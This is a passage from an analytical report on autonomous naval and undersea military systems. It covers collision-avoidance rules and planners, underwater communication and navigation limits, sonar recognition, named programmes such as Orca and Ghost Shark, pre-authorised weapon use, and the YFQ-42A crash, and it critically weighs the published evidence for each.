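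The government-led tests make this stronger evidence than a company's own report. DIU wrote in its memorandum that the Watcher has shown its "appropriateness" for the Navy's need for interceptors that can cross hundreds of miles of contested water, wait, and then sprint to stop a manoeuvring, uncooperative vessel. That list describes the need, in nearly the same words DIU used when it invited companies to compete in 2024. The memorandum, as HII quotes it, doesn't establish that the boats did each of these things against an opponent trying to escape. HII did not say how many interceptions were attempted or how many succeeded. It also did not explain what was degraded in the last kind of test, which could have been GPS, communications or something else.

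China has been showing unmanned boats working together for longer. In 2018 the Chinese company Yunzhou filmed 56 small ones moving in formation near the mouth of the Pearl River, and in 2021 it showed a group of faster ones surrounding a target boat and driving it off. Chinese state industry also builds much larger vessels, and at the 2024 Zhuhai air show it displayed the JARI-USV-A, a trimaran of about 58 metres designed to carry missiles. These were all demonstrations or exhibits by the makers, and none of the boats has a public combat record. A formation of 56 boats is easier to program than it looks, since each boat can keep a set distance from its neighbours. Surrounding an evading boat takes real coordination, but the maker decides how difficult the target is to catch in its own film.

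Saronic claims that its Corsairs can also work in swarms. In one trial, described by Marine Industry News, eight of them operated more than 70 nautical miles offshore and covered over 4,500 nautical miles between them. The published figures cover distance, harbour passages and waiting time, so they don't show whether the boats reacted to each other or simply operated at the same time.

The Hindustan Times article also reports that one operator can control up to a hundred of Saronic's boats. That can only mean giving orders and watching for problems, because nobody can steer a hundred boats at once. When the US Navy sent 54 radio-controlled explosive boats against beach obstacles in southern France in 1944, it needed one control vessel for every two boats. (CENTCOM overlooked them when it claimed that Bandar Abbas was the first American use of sea drones in combat.) If the software can reduce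 the work that much, this would be its most valuable contribution. A fair test would count how many boats need attention at the same moment. If each boat needs a person for just one minute an hour, a hundred boats need 100 minutes of attention every hour, which is more than one operator can give.

### What the software has shown

The same Corsair trial is the best published example of endurance in a small boat. It included five days of continuous autonomous waiting at sea and more than 30 autonomous passages through harbours. According to Beattie, Saronic concluded that a Corsair can wait at sea for more than 50 days. If Saronic based this on the five-day run, it extrapolated tenfold. That is reasonable for fuel use but not for reliability, because a breakdown is more likely on a longer mission.

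The harbour passages are more interesting than the mileage because harbours are crowded and leave little room for error. But people supervised these missions remotely, and the most important figure is how often they stepped in. The table lists the strongest public examples of each ability and the human role in each.

| Ability | Examples | Human control | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance | Sea Hunter's passage of over 2,000 nautical miles; a Corsair's five days of waiting | People set the task; interventions not published | Leidos; Saronic |
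| Navigation | Seahawk's run between waypoints without GPS; over 30 harbour passages by Corsairs | People chose the waypoints and could take over; harbour missions supervised remotely | Leidos; Saronic |
| Teamwork between boats | Yunzhou's formation of 56 boats and its group interception | Not public | Yunzhou |
| Attack on a moving ship | Three Russian warships sunk by Maguras in 2024 | Remote pilots steered | Ukrainian military intelligence, with video |
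| Attack on a fixed target | Three Corsairs at Bandar Abbas | Not public; a data link was almost certainly working | CENTCOM, with video |

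## How does an unmanned ship avoid a collision?

To get through a harbour by itself, as Saronic reports its Corsairs have done more than 30 times, a boat has to detect other traffic, work out who must give way and turn in time. Human officers follow international rules for this, known as COLREGs. The rules came into force in July 1977, according to *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. They apply to "all vessels upon the high seas", including warships. Rule 1 in *International regulations for the prevention of collision at sea (1972)* lets governments prescribe extra lights and signals for their warships, but this permission does not cover how the ships steer.

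### The rules a machine has to apply

Rule 5 of *COLREG* (2026) requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". On an unmanned ship, cameras and microphones have to replace eyes and ears. Rule 8 requires a ship to act early and make its action obvious. A turn should be large enough for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar, because a series of small turns leaves them unsure what the ship is doing.

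*Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the next three rules, which cover the ways two ships can meet. A ship overtaking another keeps clear of it (Rule 13). Two ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard, or right (Rule 14). When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead of the other (Rule 15).

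The give-way ship must act early and substantially (Rule 16). The other ship, called the stand-on ship, holds its course and speed so the give-way ship can predict where it will be (Rule 17). The stand-on ship may manoeuvre once the give-way ship is clearly failing to act, and it must do so when the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

A programmer could write most of this as a list of conditions, but Rule 2 is much harder. It holds a ship responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires, even one that no other rule mentions. It also requires a ship to depart from the rules when "special circumstances" make that necessary to avoid immediate danger, and nobody can list all those circumstances in advance. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) explains that avoiding the collision takes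 precedence over strict compliance.

Even the ordinary rules contain few numbers. Terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), so each team of engineers picks its own. *Staying on Spec* (2026) defines an encounter as head-on if the other ship approaches from within 10 degrees either side of the bow. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) instead compare the two vessels' courses, and for their trials on a lake they counted an encounter as head-on if the courses were within about 30 degrees of exactly opposite.

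These definitions can classify the same encounter differently. Suppose two equally fast ships are on a collision course and each has the other 12 degrees off its bow. Their courses are then 24 degrees from exactly opposite. The ships are crossing under the first definition, so only one of them should turn, but they are meeting head-on under the second, so both should.

### From sensors to tracks

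Radar measures distance well and works in the dark, but it can lose a small wooden or plastic boat among the echoes from waves. Cameras show what an object is and give its direction precisely, but they are poor at measuring distance. The third main source of information is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio broadcast of a ship's identity, position, course and speed. AIS can reveal a ship behind a headland, but only if that ship has a working transmitter and broadcasts accurate data.

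Software combines these sources into tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position and velocity. When a detection arrives, the software compares it with the predicted position of each tracked object. It assigns the detection to the best match, or starts a new track if nothing fits. It then updates the track with a weighted average, in which each measurement's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. If radar gives a bearing of 45 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a camera gives 46 degrees with a typical error of half a degree, the camera gets four times the weight and the combined bearing is 45.8 degrees.

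A wrong match can do more harm than a noisy measurement. If the software attaches a yacht's radar echo to a tanker's AIS report, it will track one ship where there are two.

Fog makes cameras much less useful, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) warns that poor images can delay the detection of other vessels. Some designers therefore rely less on cameras. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a boat whose software builds an overhead picture from radar, AIS and charts, which supply positions directly.

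The software then has to predict where everything is going. The simplest assumption is that every ship keeps its present course and speed.

### A crossing, worked through

On that assumption, two numbers describe the danger. The distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is how near the ships will get, and the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long that will take. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to own ship, and **w** its velocity minus own ship's velocity. Then

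TCPA = −(**r** · **w**) / |**w**|²

DCPA = |**r** + **w** × TCPA|

Suppose own ship is going north at 12 knots. Another ship, 2 nautical miles east and 2 north of it, is going west at 12 knots. With the eastward component first, **r** is (2, 2) and **w** is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). So **r** · **w** is −48, |**w**|² is 288, and TCPA is 48/288 of an hour, or 10 minutes. By then the other ship has moved 2 miles west and 2 miles south relative to own ship, so DCPA is zero and they collide. Until then the other ship stays 45 degrees off own ship's starboard bow as it gets closer, and sailors treat a steady bearing like this as the classic warning of a collision.

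The other ship is to starboard, so own ship has to give way. If it turns 60 degrees to starboard, its velocity becomes (10.4, 6) and **w** becomes (−22.4, −6). The closest approach now comes after 6.3 minutes, at about 1.4 nautical miles, and own ship passes astern of the other.

Because the ships are equally fast and on a collision course, a starboard turn gives

DCPA = distance at the moment of the turn × sin(half the angle of the turn)

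This shows why Rule 8 asks for early and obvious action. A 10-degree turn from the same position gives a DCPA of only 0.25 nautical miles, and the other crew might not notice it. Waiting five minutes before the 60-degree turn halves the passing distance to 0.7 nautical miles. (A real ship does slightly worse, because it takes time to turn.)

The right manoeuvre depends on more than passing distance. A 60-degree turn to port would also keep the ships at least 1.4 nautical miles apart. But own ship would cross ahead of the other, which it should avoid under Rule 15, and the closest approach would come after 24 minutes, leaving much more time for something to go wrong.

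### Rule-based planning

A rule-based planner classifies the encounter, looks up the ship's duty and produces a course that fulfils it. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) describes simulated ships that work this way. In thousands of encounters, these ships never collided with each other, and nearly all reached their goals.

An engineer can read a rule-based program to find out why a ship turned, but the program works less well in situations the programmer did not anticipate. Cui and colleagues argue that rule-based methods produce indecisive or overly cautious manoeuvres around several ships, or a mixture of ships and fixed obstacles. Fuzzy logic can soften the thresholds in the rules by replacing yes-or-no conditions with degrees. One system in the review of human-machine interfaces turns distance, speed and manoeuvrability into graded advice such as "slightly adjust"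 or "strongly avoid".

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control, which the ETH team used as a benchmark for steering, can also choose a manoeuvre. The planner simulates possible manoeuvres, scores each one, carries out the first step of the best and then repeats the process. Engineers can write the COLREGs as hard limits that exclude unlawful manoeuvres, or as penalties that worsen their scores.

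Trevisan and colleagues chose costs, so that a boat with no lawful way out can break a rule instead of crashing. Ten times a second, their planner tries at least 1,000 sequences of thruster commands, each 10 seconds long. Four of these are ready-made manoeuvres, including braking, so that it always considers giving way. In simulation, each time step in a collision cost 2,000 points and each time step in breach of a rule cost 100. The planner averages the sequences, with weights proportional to

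e^(−(*S* − *S*min) / *λ*)

where *S* is a sequence's cost, *S*min is the lowest cost found, and *λ* controls how strongly the cheapest sequences dominate. At the starting value of *λ*, which is 15, a single time step of rule-breaking reduces a sequence's weight about 800-fold.

The planner also predicts what the other boats will probably do in response. Trevisan and colleagues tested it on maps of Amsterdam's canals with two or four boats. In 780 simulated runs, no boats collided or got stuck blocking each other. The runs covered three versions, one of which had a single computer steering every boat. All three rule violations occurred in the 260 runs of the most realistic version, in which each boat had to estimate where the others were going.

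An older rule-aware planner, which two of the same researchers had helped design, finished only 52 of 100 head-on encounters and 74 of 100 crossings. Most of its failures were deadlocks. It encoded the rules as a smooth penalty that acted like a force pushing the boats apart, and in a narrow canal they could get stuck.

A more revealing comparison was with a version of the new planner that assumed other boats would hold their course. That version failed in 8 of 100 head-on encounters, 2 of 100 crossings and 18 of 60 runs with four boats. In a quarter of the head-on runs, both boats turned left. A planner does much better if it expects others to react, but every boat in these tests ran the same software, so their reactions were unusually easy to predict.

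The team then put the planner on two real boats, each 90 centimetres long and weighing 15 kilograms. The boats met in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters on a lake, with no collisions or rule violations. That is encouraging, but 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The boats' top speed was only 0.3 metres a second, and they sent each other their positions by WiFi, so the trial did not test detection or tracking.

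### Reinforcement learning

Rewarding a learned controller for obeying the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, encourages it to follow them, but it can still break a rule if doing so earns more reward elsewhere. Cui and colleagues built one such policy for comparison. It earned a fixed bonus for each lawful action and lost points as the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time to that point (TCPA) got smaller.

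Sim2Sea uses a hand-written filter. Once a second, the filter removes any of 18 possible headings that would soon lead to a collision, and the policy picks from the rest. In simulation, Sim2Sea reached its goal in 93% of runs along a coastline and 90% into a port, compared with 83% and 77% for a policy rewarded for obeying the COLREGs. A conventional controller that used the same kind of geometric check, but no learning, reached the goal in 70% and 67% of runs. Sim2Sea's developers attribute these lower rates to the controller ignoring the boat's momentum and delays.

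These percentages probably come from 30 runs each (ten for each of three training runs), so the ten-point gap on the coastline is about three runs and could easily be due to chance. The failures include running out of time as well as collisions. The other vessels in the simulation moved in fixed loops and never gave way. The reward described for Sim2Sea has no term for the COLREGs, so its higher success rate doesn't show whether it obeyed them.

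Sim2Sea tested its policy at sea on a 17-ton boat travelling at 10 knots with an operator aboard. The coastline and fixed obstacles were virtual, and the software added real vessels from their AIS broadcasts. The team reports smooth, collision-free navigation and says it knows of no earlier success of this kind on a vessel this large. It does not give the number of runs or encounters with real ships, so the failure rate is unknown. Two simplified versions of the policy did worse. One, trained without random variation in the simulator, weaved from side to side. The other, which had no memory of recent observations, steered erratically and had collisions, presumably with the virtual obstacles.

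In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) write each collision-avoidance duty in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Roughly, if an encounter persists, the give-way ship must turn far enough within a set time and be off the collision course within twice that time. The software can then calculate by what margin a ship met or broke the rule. A search algorithm looks for movements of the other ship that make the learned policy fail, and adds those encounters to the policy's training. They report that this made compliance more consistent in simulations with two ships.

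| Study | Method | Simulation | Real water |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* | Rule-based | Thousands of encounters; no collisions between ships using the model | No trial reported |
| Trevisan and colleagues | Model predictive control, rules as costs | 780 runs; no collisions or deadlocks | 20 encounters between two 15-kilogram boats; no failures |
| Cui and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a hand-written filter | 7% and 10% of runs failed | 17-ton boat; number of runs not given |
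| Müller and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on encounters chosen to make it fail | Two ships; more consistent compliance | No trial reported |

The table can't show which method is best, because the tasks were so different. A planner fails in a head-on meeting in a canal for different reasons than when entering a port past moving obstacles. A fair comparison would run all the planners through the same encounters, with the same sensor errors and with other ships that don't use the planner being tested.

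### Several ships at once

The COLREGs assign duties to pairs of ships. If one vessel is crossing from port and another from starboard, a ship must hold its course for the first and turn for the second, and it can't do both. A human officer then relies on Rule 2 and seamanship. By its own account, the work on posetal games is the first systematic extension of the pairwise rules to any number of vessels.

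Computing time is a smaller problem. On a laptop-class processor, Trevisan and colleagues' planner took 81 milliseconds to plan for two boats and 212 milliseconds for five. The second figure is too slow for ten updates a second, but a large ship turns slowly, and Cui and colleagues managed with one update a second.

### Small craft

Many small boats do not appear on AIS. The convention text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. That leaves out most fishing boats, yachts and kayaks. Sim2Sea's sea trials added real vessels from AIS, so they do not show how the system would deal with a boat without AIS.

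If a camera first detects a kayak at 500 metres, a ship doing 12 knots has 81 seconds to avoid it. At 25 knots, the speed the US Navy wants from its medium vessels, it has 39 seconds. Rule 6 requires a ship to keep to a speed at which it can act effectively to avoid a collision and stop in an appropriate distance, so the software should slow the ship when its sensors can't detect small objects early enough. *Solgenia* (2025) describes a test vessel on a lake that slows down along its planned path as it approaches an obstacle. Slowing down is sensible near swimmers and floating objects, since they don't follow traffic rules.

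### Vessels that break the rules

Ships break the collision regulations (COLREGs) often enough that an unmanned ship has to plan for it. The review of human-machine interfaces cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor.

The stand-on ship has the hardest decision, because it must judge when to act. If it acts too early, the give-way ship may turn at the same moment and the two manoeuvres can cancel out, but waiting too long leaves no room to avoid the collision. In the worked example, the ships are 0.85 nautical miles apart three minutes before the collision, and Rule 17 does not specify whether that is too late.

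Studies so far provide more evidence about encounters in which every vessel follows the rules than about those in which one breaks them. The *Intelligent Sailing Model* ships had collisions when other vessels ignored the rules. Müller and colleagues trained their policy against a ship that tried to make it fail but had to obey the rules, so the training included awkward behaviour but no rule-breaking. In earlier work by Trevisan's group, when a human pilot broke the rules, the autonomous boat stopped and waited for the pilot's boat to pass. That is safe in a canal, but a large ship can't stop quickly.

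### Warships that hide or face harassment

To stay hidden, a warship may switch off its lights, AIS and radar. It can still receive other ships' broadcasts and watch with cameras, but a camera mostly shows direction, not distance. In the worked example, the other ship stays at 45 degrees off the bow and would collide in 10 minutes. A ship half as far away, on the same course at the same speed, would also stay at 45 degrees but would collide in 5 minutes, so direction alone doesn't show how much time is left. The hidden ship also can't count on others to give way, because they may not have detected it. The cautious approach is to act early as the give-way ship in every encounter.

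A hostile boat can exploit a ship that follows the collision rules. If the boat keeps placing itself on the starboard bow and the ship always responds with a 60-degree turn to starboard, after three turns the ship is heading back the way it came. Stopping, as the canal boat did, would help the harasser just as much. Rule 2 gives a captain some freedom to depart from the usual responses, but someone has to decide beforehand how much of that freedom the software gets and when it should call for a person.

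### The IMO code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first safety code for autonomous cargo ships, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code. It took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026).

The Code requires an autonomous ship to comply with the COLREGs, to act in good time and to manoeuvre without creating another intolerable risk. People must be able to override the navigation system immediately, by simple means that are independent of it. A master remains responsible for the ship at all times but may be ashore if nobody is aboard. Simulation can supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them. The navigation chapter sets goals but no numerical limits, such as a minimum passing distance or a maximum rate of failed encounters.

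The Code does not cover warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service. An unmanned warship must still follow the COLREGs, but the Code does not require its navy to show that the software can do so.

IMO plans to gather experience with the Code before making it binding. A working group should start on this in December 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). A mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, according to the same article. IMO intends to base that version on the present text, so the exemption for warships will probably remain unless governments remove it.

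## What changes when the vehicle is underwater?

Seawater absorbs radio, so an undersea vehicle in difficulty often can't contact a person the way a drone boat usually can. *Underwater Messaging Using Mobile Devices* (2022) reports that a Wi-Fi signal loses up to 169 decibels per metre in seawater, which means each metre can cut its power by a factor of about 80 million billion. Satellite navigation fails for the same reason. A submerged vehicle therefore has to find its own position and make more of its own decisions than a boat or jet does.

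### Sending a picture by sound

Very-low-frequency radio penetrates some metres of seawater, but it carries only slow text messages, as *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021) explains. It also needs enormous transmitters on shore, so a submerged vehicle can receive messages but can't reply. Light can carry gigabits per second, but only over tens of metres, according to *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018). For longer distances the vehicle must use sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second.

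If an underwater vehicle finds a suspicious object, a person 10 kilometres away has to wait about 59 seconds for a sonar picture of it sent by sound. The pictures in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) are 256 pixels square with 8 bits per pixel, or 524,288 bits each. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives a data rate of about 10,000 bits a second for links of 5 to 100 kilometres. At that rate, sending one picture takes 52 seconds, and the sound takes another 6.7 seconds to arrive. Even an instant reply takes 6.7 seconds to get back to the vehicle.

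That rate is optimistic. The same survey states that low-frequency, long-range links carry only tens to hundreds of bits a second, and at 100 bits a second the picture takes 87 minutes. According to *A Survey of Rate-optimal Power Domain NOMA with Enabling Technologies* (2019), NATO's 2017 standard for acoustic messages reaches up to 10 kilometres. The standard carries about 80 bits a second, so the picture would take 1.8 hours. Compression would shorten these times but lose some detail.

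Transmitting can also reveal the vehicle, but it can be detected even when its modem is silent. Ultra Maritime (2026) claims that its sonar consistently detected, tracked and classified medium and large undersea vehicles in Lanternfish, a US Navy exercise in July 2026. The company doesn't report detection ranges or the number of misses.

The practical solution is to send conclusions instead of pictures. A 100-character report is 800 bits, which takes 10 seconds to send even at 80 bits a second. Bedrock Ocean (2026) reports that at the same exercise, its vehicles sent short acoustic updates to a surface drone, which relayed them to shore by satellite. But software aboard the vehicle then has to interpret the picture, and the person ashore can't easily check its interpretation.

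### Position after a day submerged

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and turns it measures. Small sensor errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads a thousandth of a g too high, the position error at first equals half the false acceleration times the square of the elapsed time, or about 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Over hours the error grows more steadily, so engineers quote it as a distance per hour.

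Most undersea vehicles also carry a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed and calculates the vehicle's speed from the change in the echo's pitch. *Robust Model-Aided Inertial Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2018) gives typical error rates, and the last column of the table shows those rates multiplied by 24.

| Equipment | Error per hour | Error after a day |
|---|---|---|
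| Navigation-grade inertial unit (over $100,000) alone | About 1 km | About 24 km |
| Doppler log without a navigation-grade unit | 22 m | 528 m |
| Doppler log with a navigation-grade unit | 8 m | 192 m |

The best systems do better, with an error of 0.01% of the distance travelled according to *Improving Self-Consistency in Underwater Mapping Through Laser-Based Loop Closure (Extended)* (2023). A vehicle moving at 2 metres a second covers 173 kilometres in a day, so its error would be about 17 metres. That requires very careful calibration. *Information-Aided DVL Calibration* (2026) lists misalignment between the Doppler velocity log and the vehicle among the usual errors, and a misalignment of 0.1 degrees would put the vehicle about 300 metres to one side over that distance.

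The log also stops working where the water is too deep for its sound to reach the bottom and return. The vehicle can surface for a satellite fix, but then someone may see it. Acoustic beacons on the seabed can supply a position, but someone has to install them first.

Where a good map exists, navigating by seabed features avoids both problems. Suppose the map gives depths of 80, 84, 91 and 97 metres at 100-metre intervals along the route. According to its position estimate, the vehicle should measure 80, 84 and 91, but it measures 84, 91 and 97. It is probably 100 metres further along than estimated. Depth readings over a flat seabed can't reveal such an error, and over a repetitive seabed they can closely match the wrong part of the map.

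Learned software can help when the log is missing. In sea trials described in *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026), a neural network that modelled the vehicle's motion replaced the log. Average drift was about 100 metres an hour with either method. The network did better than the log in a strong current but worse in two trials on another day. The missions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the hourly figure is an extrapolation, and extending it to a full day would be a guess.

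### Steering with extra weight aboard

Depth is easier to control than position because a pressure sensor measures it directly. Hand-written control laws have held depth and heading on undersea vehicles for decades. Learned control was also used on real undersea vehicles before modern deep reinforcement learning, and *AquaOrbit* (2026) cites examples.

In *CORL-AUV*, Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a 26-kilogram research vehicle with six thrusters and ran them in a tank and in the sea without retraining. The policies differed in how the training simulator calculated drag. One simulator treated the vehicle as a box. The second used coefficients the team measured by cutting the real vehicle's thrusters and letting it coast. The third used a neural network trained on detailed simulations of water flow.

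The team then trained the policies to handle variations in buoyancy and balance, and attached 0.907 kilograms, about 3.5% of the vehicle's mass, to its stern. In five tank runs, the policy trained with the detailed drag model reached all 15 waypoints, while the other two policies reached none. Five successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

The simulator had also predicted success for the policy based on coasting measurements. That policy's simulated reward barely fell when the team added the variations, yet the real vehicle failed completely. A mine-laying vehicle changes weight and balance every time it releases a mine. Large vehicles can compensate with ballast tanks, but a learned controller would still need testing at every stage of unloading.

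In a calm bay in the US Virgin Islands, the policy with the detailed drag model had a median tracking error 19% lower than the box-model policy's. These trials did not include a conventional controller, so they don't show whether learned control was better than conventional control.

### Faults with nobody to call

A research submersible with a serious fault typically drops a weight and floats to the surface. Off an enemy coast this could hand the vehicle to the enemy, so the software may have to choose between surfacing, settling on the bottom and trying to get home. With a weak battery, slowing down helps a lot. Propulsion power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so at half speed the vehicle needs an eighth of the power for twice as long, or a quarter of the energy. (The electronics use power the whole time, so the real saving is smaller.)

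At Lanternfish, software from Integer Technologies tracked the vehicles' energy margin, equipment condition and ability to finish the mission. The companies' account describes monitoring, which is easier than deciding what to do after a breakdown.

### Recognising an object on sonar

Moore and colleagues tested neural networks on 500,000 sonar images from three areas of seabed. They trained each network on two areas and tested it on the third, which is much fairer than testing it on a seabed it has already seen. The best network scored 92.24 on F1, which combines the share of real targets a network finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Two smaller networks from earlier research scored about 70.

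The score of 92 is less impressive in open water. The team used about 30 harmless objects for every 7 targets. If the network finds 92% of targets and 92% of its alarms are correct, then among 700 targets and 3,000 harmless objects it finds 644 targets and raises 56 false alarms. But the team's validation set had 159 harmless objects for each target, or 111,300 for 700 targets. If the network flagged the same share of targets and of harmless objects there, it would raise about 2,080 false alarms, and only 24% of its alarms would be correct.

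That may be good enough for a survey, where a diver or a second vehicle can check each alarm, but it is nowhere near good enough for releasing a weapon. The F1 score also uses the alarm threshold that gave the best result, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. The test used recorded images, so it did not cover a network running aboard a vehicle at sea.

### Orca, Ghost Shark and Manta Ray

Boeing's Orca is a diesel-electric vehicle about 16 metres long without its optional payload section, and Boeing gives its range as up to 6,500 nautical miles. The US Navy ordered five, due by the end of 2022. In September 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the project was at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. It also found that the Navy had not required Boeing to show it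 was ready to build the vehicles. A first vehicle, meant for testing, arrived in December 2023. The GAO's figures are independent evidence about cost and schedule, but they don't measure how well the Orca navigates or handles faults.

Australia's Ghost Shark has kept much closer to its schedule. In December 2022 its maker, Anduril, promised three prototypes over three years and a vehicle ready for manufacture by the end of 2025, according to Manufacturers' Monthly's *Anduril names autonomous submarine program*. The company completed the first production vehicle on 31 October 2025, as Il Giornale's *Scende in campo il "Ghost shark"* reports. By then Australia had signed a A$1.7 billion contract for several dozen vehicles, according to Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026).

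There is much less public evidence of what the Ghost Shark can do by itself. Il Giornale reports that Anduril's Lattice software controls propulsion, navigation and mission decisions, but doesn't specify which of these functions are learned. In October 2026 Australia's defence industry minister announced three approved payloads: up to 12 naval mines, Altius aerial drones and equipment for special forces. UA.News' *Australia approves mines and drones for Ghost Shark* reports that the approval followed closed trials, so outsiders have only the minister's account of the results. That month Ghost Sharks also took part in an exercise off California with American and British forces, according to Sözcü's *Mürettebatsız yeni silah 'hayalet köpekbalığı' sahaya iniyor*.

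An Australian admiral said in 2022 that the navy would be able to "reprogram mid-mission". Sending a one-megabyte update by acoustic modem would take 13 minutes at 10,000 bits a second and more than a day at 80 bits a second. A vehicle would probably have to surface to receive anything larger than a short order.

DARPA's Manta Ray, built by Northrop Grumman, is designed to sustain long missions, partly by anchoring itself to the seabed to save energy. DARPA reported that dives off southern California in February and March 2024 tested its buoyancy, propellers and control surfaces. The dives are evidence that the unusual hull works, but DARPA did not say in its announcement how long the vehicle had operated without help.

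### China's large vehicles and the Novorossiysk strike

China showed two undersea vehicles, each 18 to 20 metres long, at its 2025 Victory Parade, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Mothership Could Change Undersea Warfare*. It has also been testing two larger types, 35 to 45 metres long, off Hainan. A ship under construction in Shanghai could probably carry four of them, according to a Naval News analysis of satellite images cited in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la Chine construit un porte-drones géant* (2026). Rogoway's *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (2026) reports a second, smaller ship.

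Apart from the parade, most of this comes from outside analysts' reading of satellite images. The images are good evidence of size and investment, but they can't show how far a vehicle travels by itself, how accurately it navigates or which weapons it carries.

On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, claimed that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had put a Russian Kilo-class submarine out of action in the port of Novorossiysk. The SBU says this was the first successful attack on a submarine by underwater drones. TRT World's *Ukraine claims first underwater drone attack on Russian submarine* reports that the SBU's video shows a large explosion at a pier near a docked submarine, and that Reuters confirmed the location. The explosion is well established, but Russia's Black Sea Fleet denied that the attack had damaged any vessel.

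The strike provides little evidence about autonomy. *SSU blew up Russian submarine for first time* quotes the SBU on the damage and the submarine's value, but not on how the drones navigated. A docked submarine stays in one place, so a drone could in principle have followed a preplanned route. A person could also have steered it through a trailing antenna or cable.

### Permission given in advance

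In July 2026 an operator ordered a YFQ-44A to engage a target, and the jet then fired. A submerged vehicle can't wait for an order in the same way, because it might be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest friendly receiver and transmitting a request could alert the target. A commander who wants it to attack while submerged therefore has to authorise the attack before it leaves, with limits on area, time and type of target. For example, it might be authorised to attack one class of submarine, within certain coordinates, until midnight on the 14th.

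The area limit depends on navigation. Suppose the permitted area is 50 kilometres wide. After a day on inertial navigation alone, with an error of up to 24 kilometres in either direction, the vehicle is certain to be inside only if its calculated position is within the middle 2 kilometres. If the error is 192 metres, it can use nearly the whole area. The target limit depends on recognition, which has the same problem of false alarms. The time limit is the easiest to enforce because it needs only a clock.

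Circumstances can also change before the time runs out. If the vehicle raises an antenna every 12 hours, it could attack almost 12 hours after its commander orders it to stop. Designers could instead require a regular radio message to keep the weapon armed. That would be safer, but an enemy could disarm the vehicle by jamming the message.

Navies have delegated such decisions to machines before. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. It listened for passing vessels, ignored surface ships and released its torpedo at a submarine without a person approving the shot. A successor, Hammerhead, works on the same principle, and the Navy wants the Orca to lay it.

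The comparison with a moored mine is fair as far as human approval goes, but the mine stays where its crew put it. A vehicle that hunts for targets can stray into a shipping lane because of a navigation error and meet many more vessels on the way. However, it can return to base when its authorization expires, whereas someone has to clear a minefield.

Australia plans several roles for the Ghost Shark, including laying mines. People can decide beforehand where a minefield goes, but the vehicle's accuracy still matters, because a mine 500 metres from its charted position endangers friendly ships and whoever has to clear it later.

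Firing torpedoes from an uncrewed submarine removes another human check. In September 2026 the Royal Navy launched an American Mk 48 torpedo from its uncrewed submarine Excalibur, according to Barrett (2026), in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*. The Mk 48 can trail a guidance wire, which lets the crew of an ordinary submarine redirect it after launch. If an uncrewed submarine is out of contact with its base, only software could use the wire to redirect the torpedo.

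## How have these systems failed so far?

When an undersea vehicle breaks down out of contact, there may be no one to see it. Most of the accidents that have become public happened during tests near an airport, in a marina or off the US coast. The loss of an uncrewed jet is the best explained of these.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, one of General Atomics' YFQ-42As crashed shortly after take-off at the company's airport in the California desert. The aircraft was destroyed, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", which the company corrected with a software change. That finding comes from a joint investigation by the company and the Air Force, the two organisations with the most interest in the programme. Flights resumed on 20 May, according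 to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) points out that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software. The crash therefore isn't evidence of whether the mission software makes good decisions, but it does show that good decisions don't help if the autopilot can't fly the aircraft.

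### Running the model backwards

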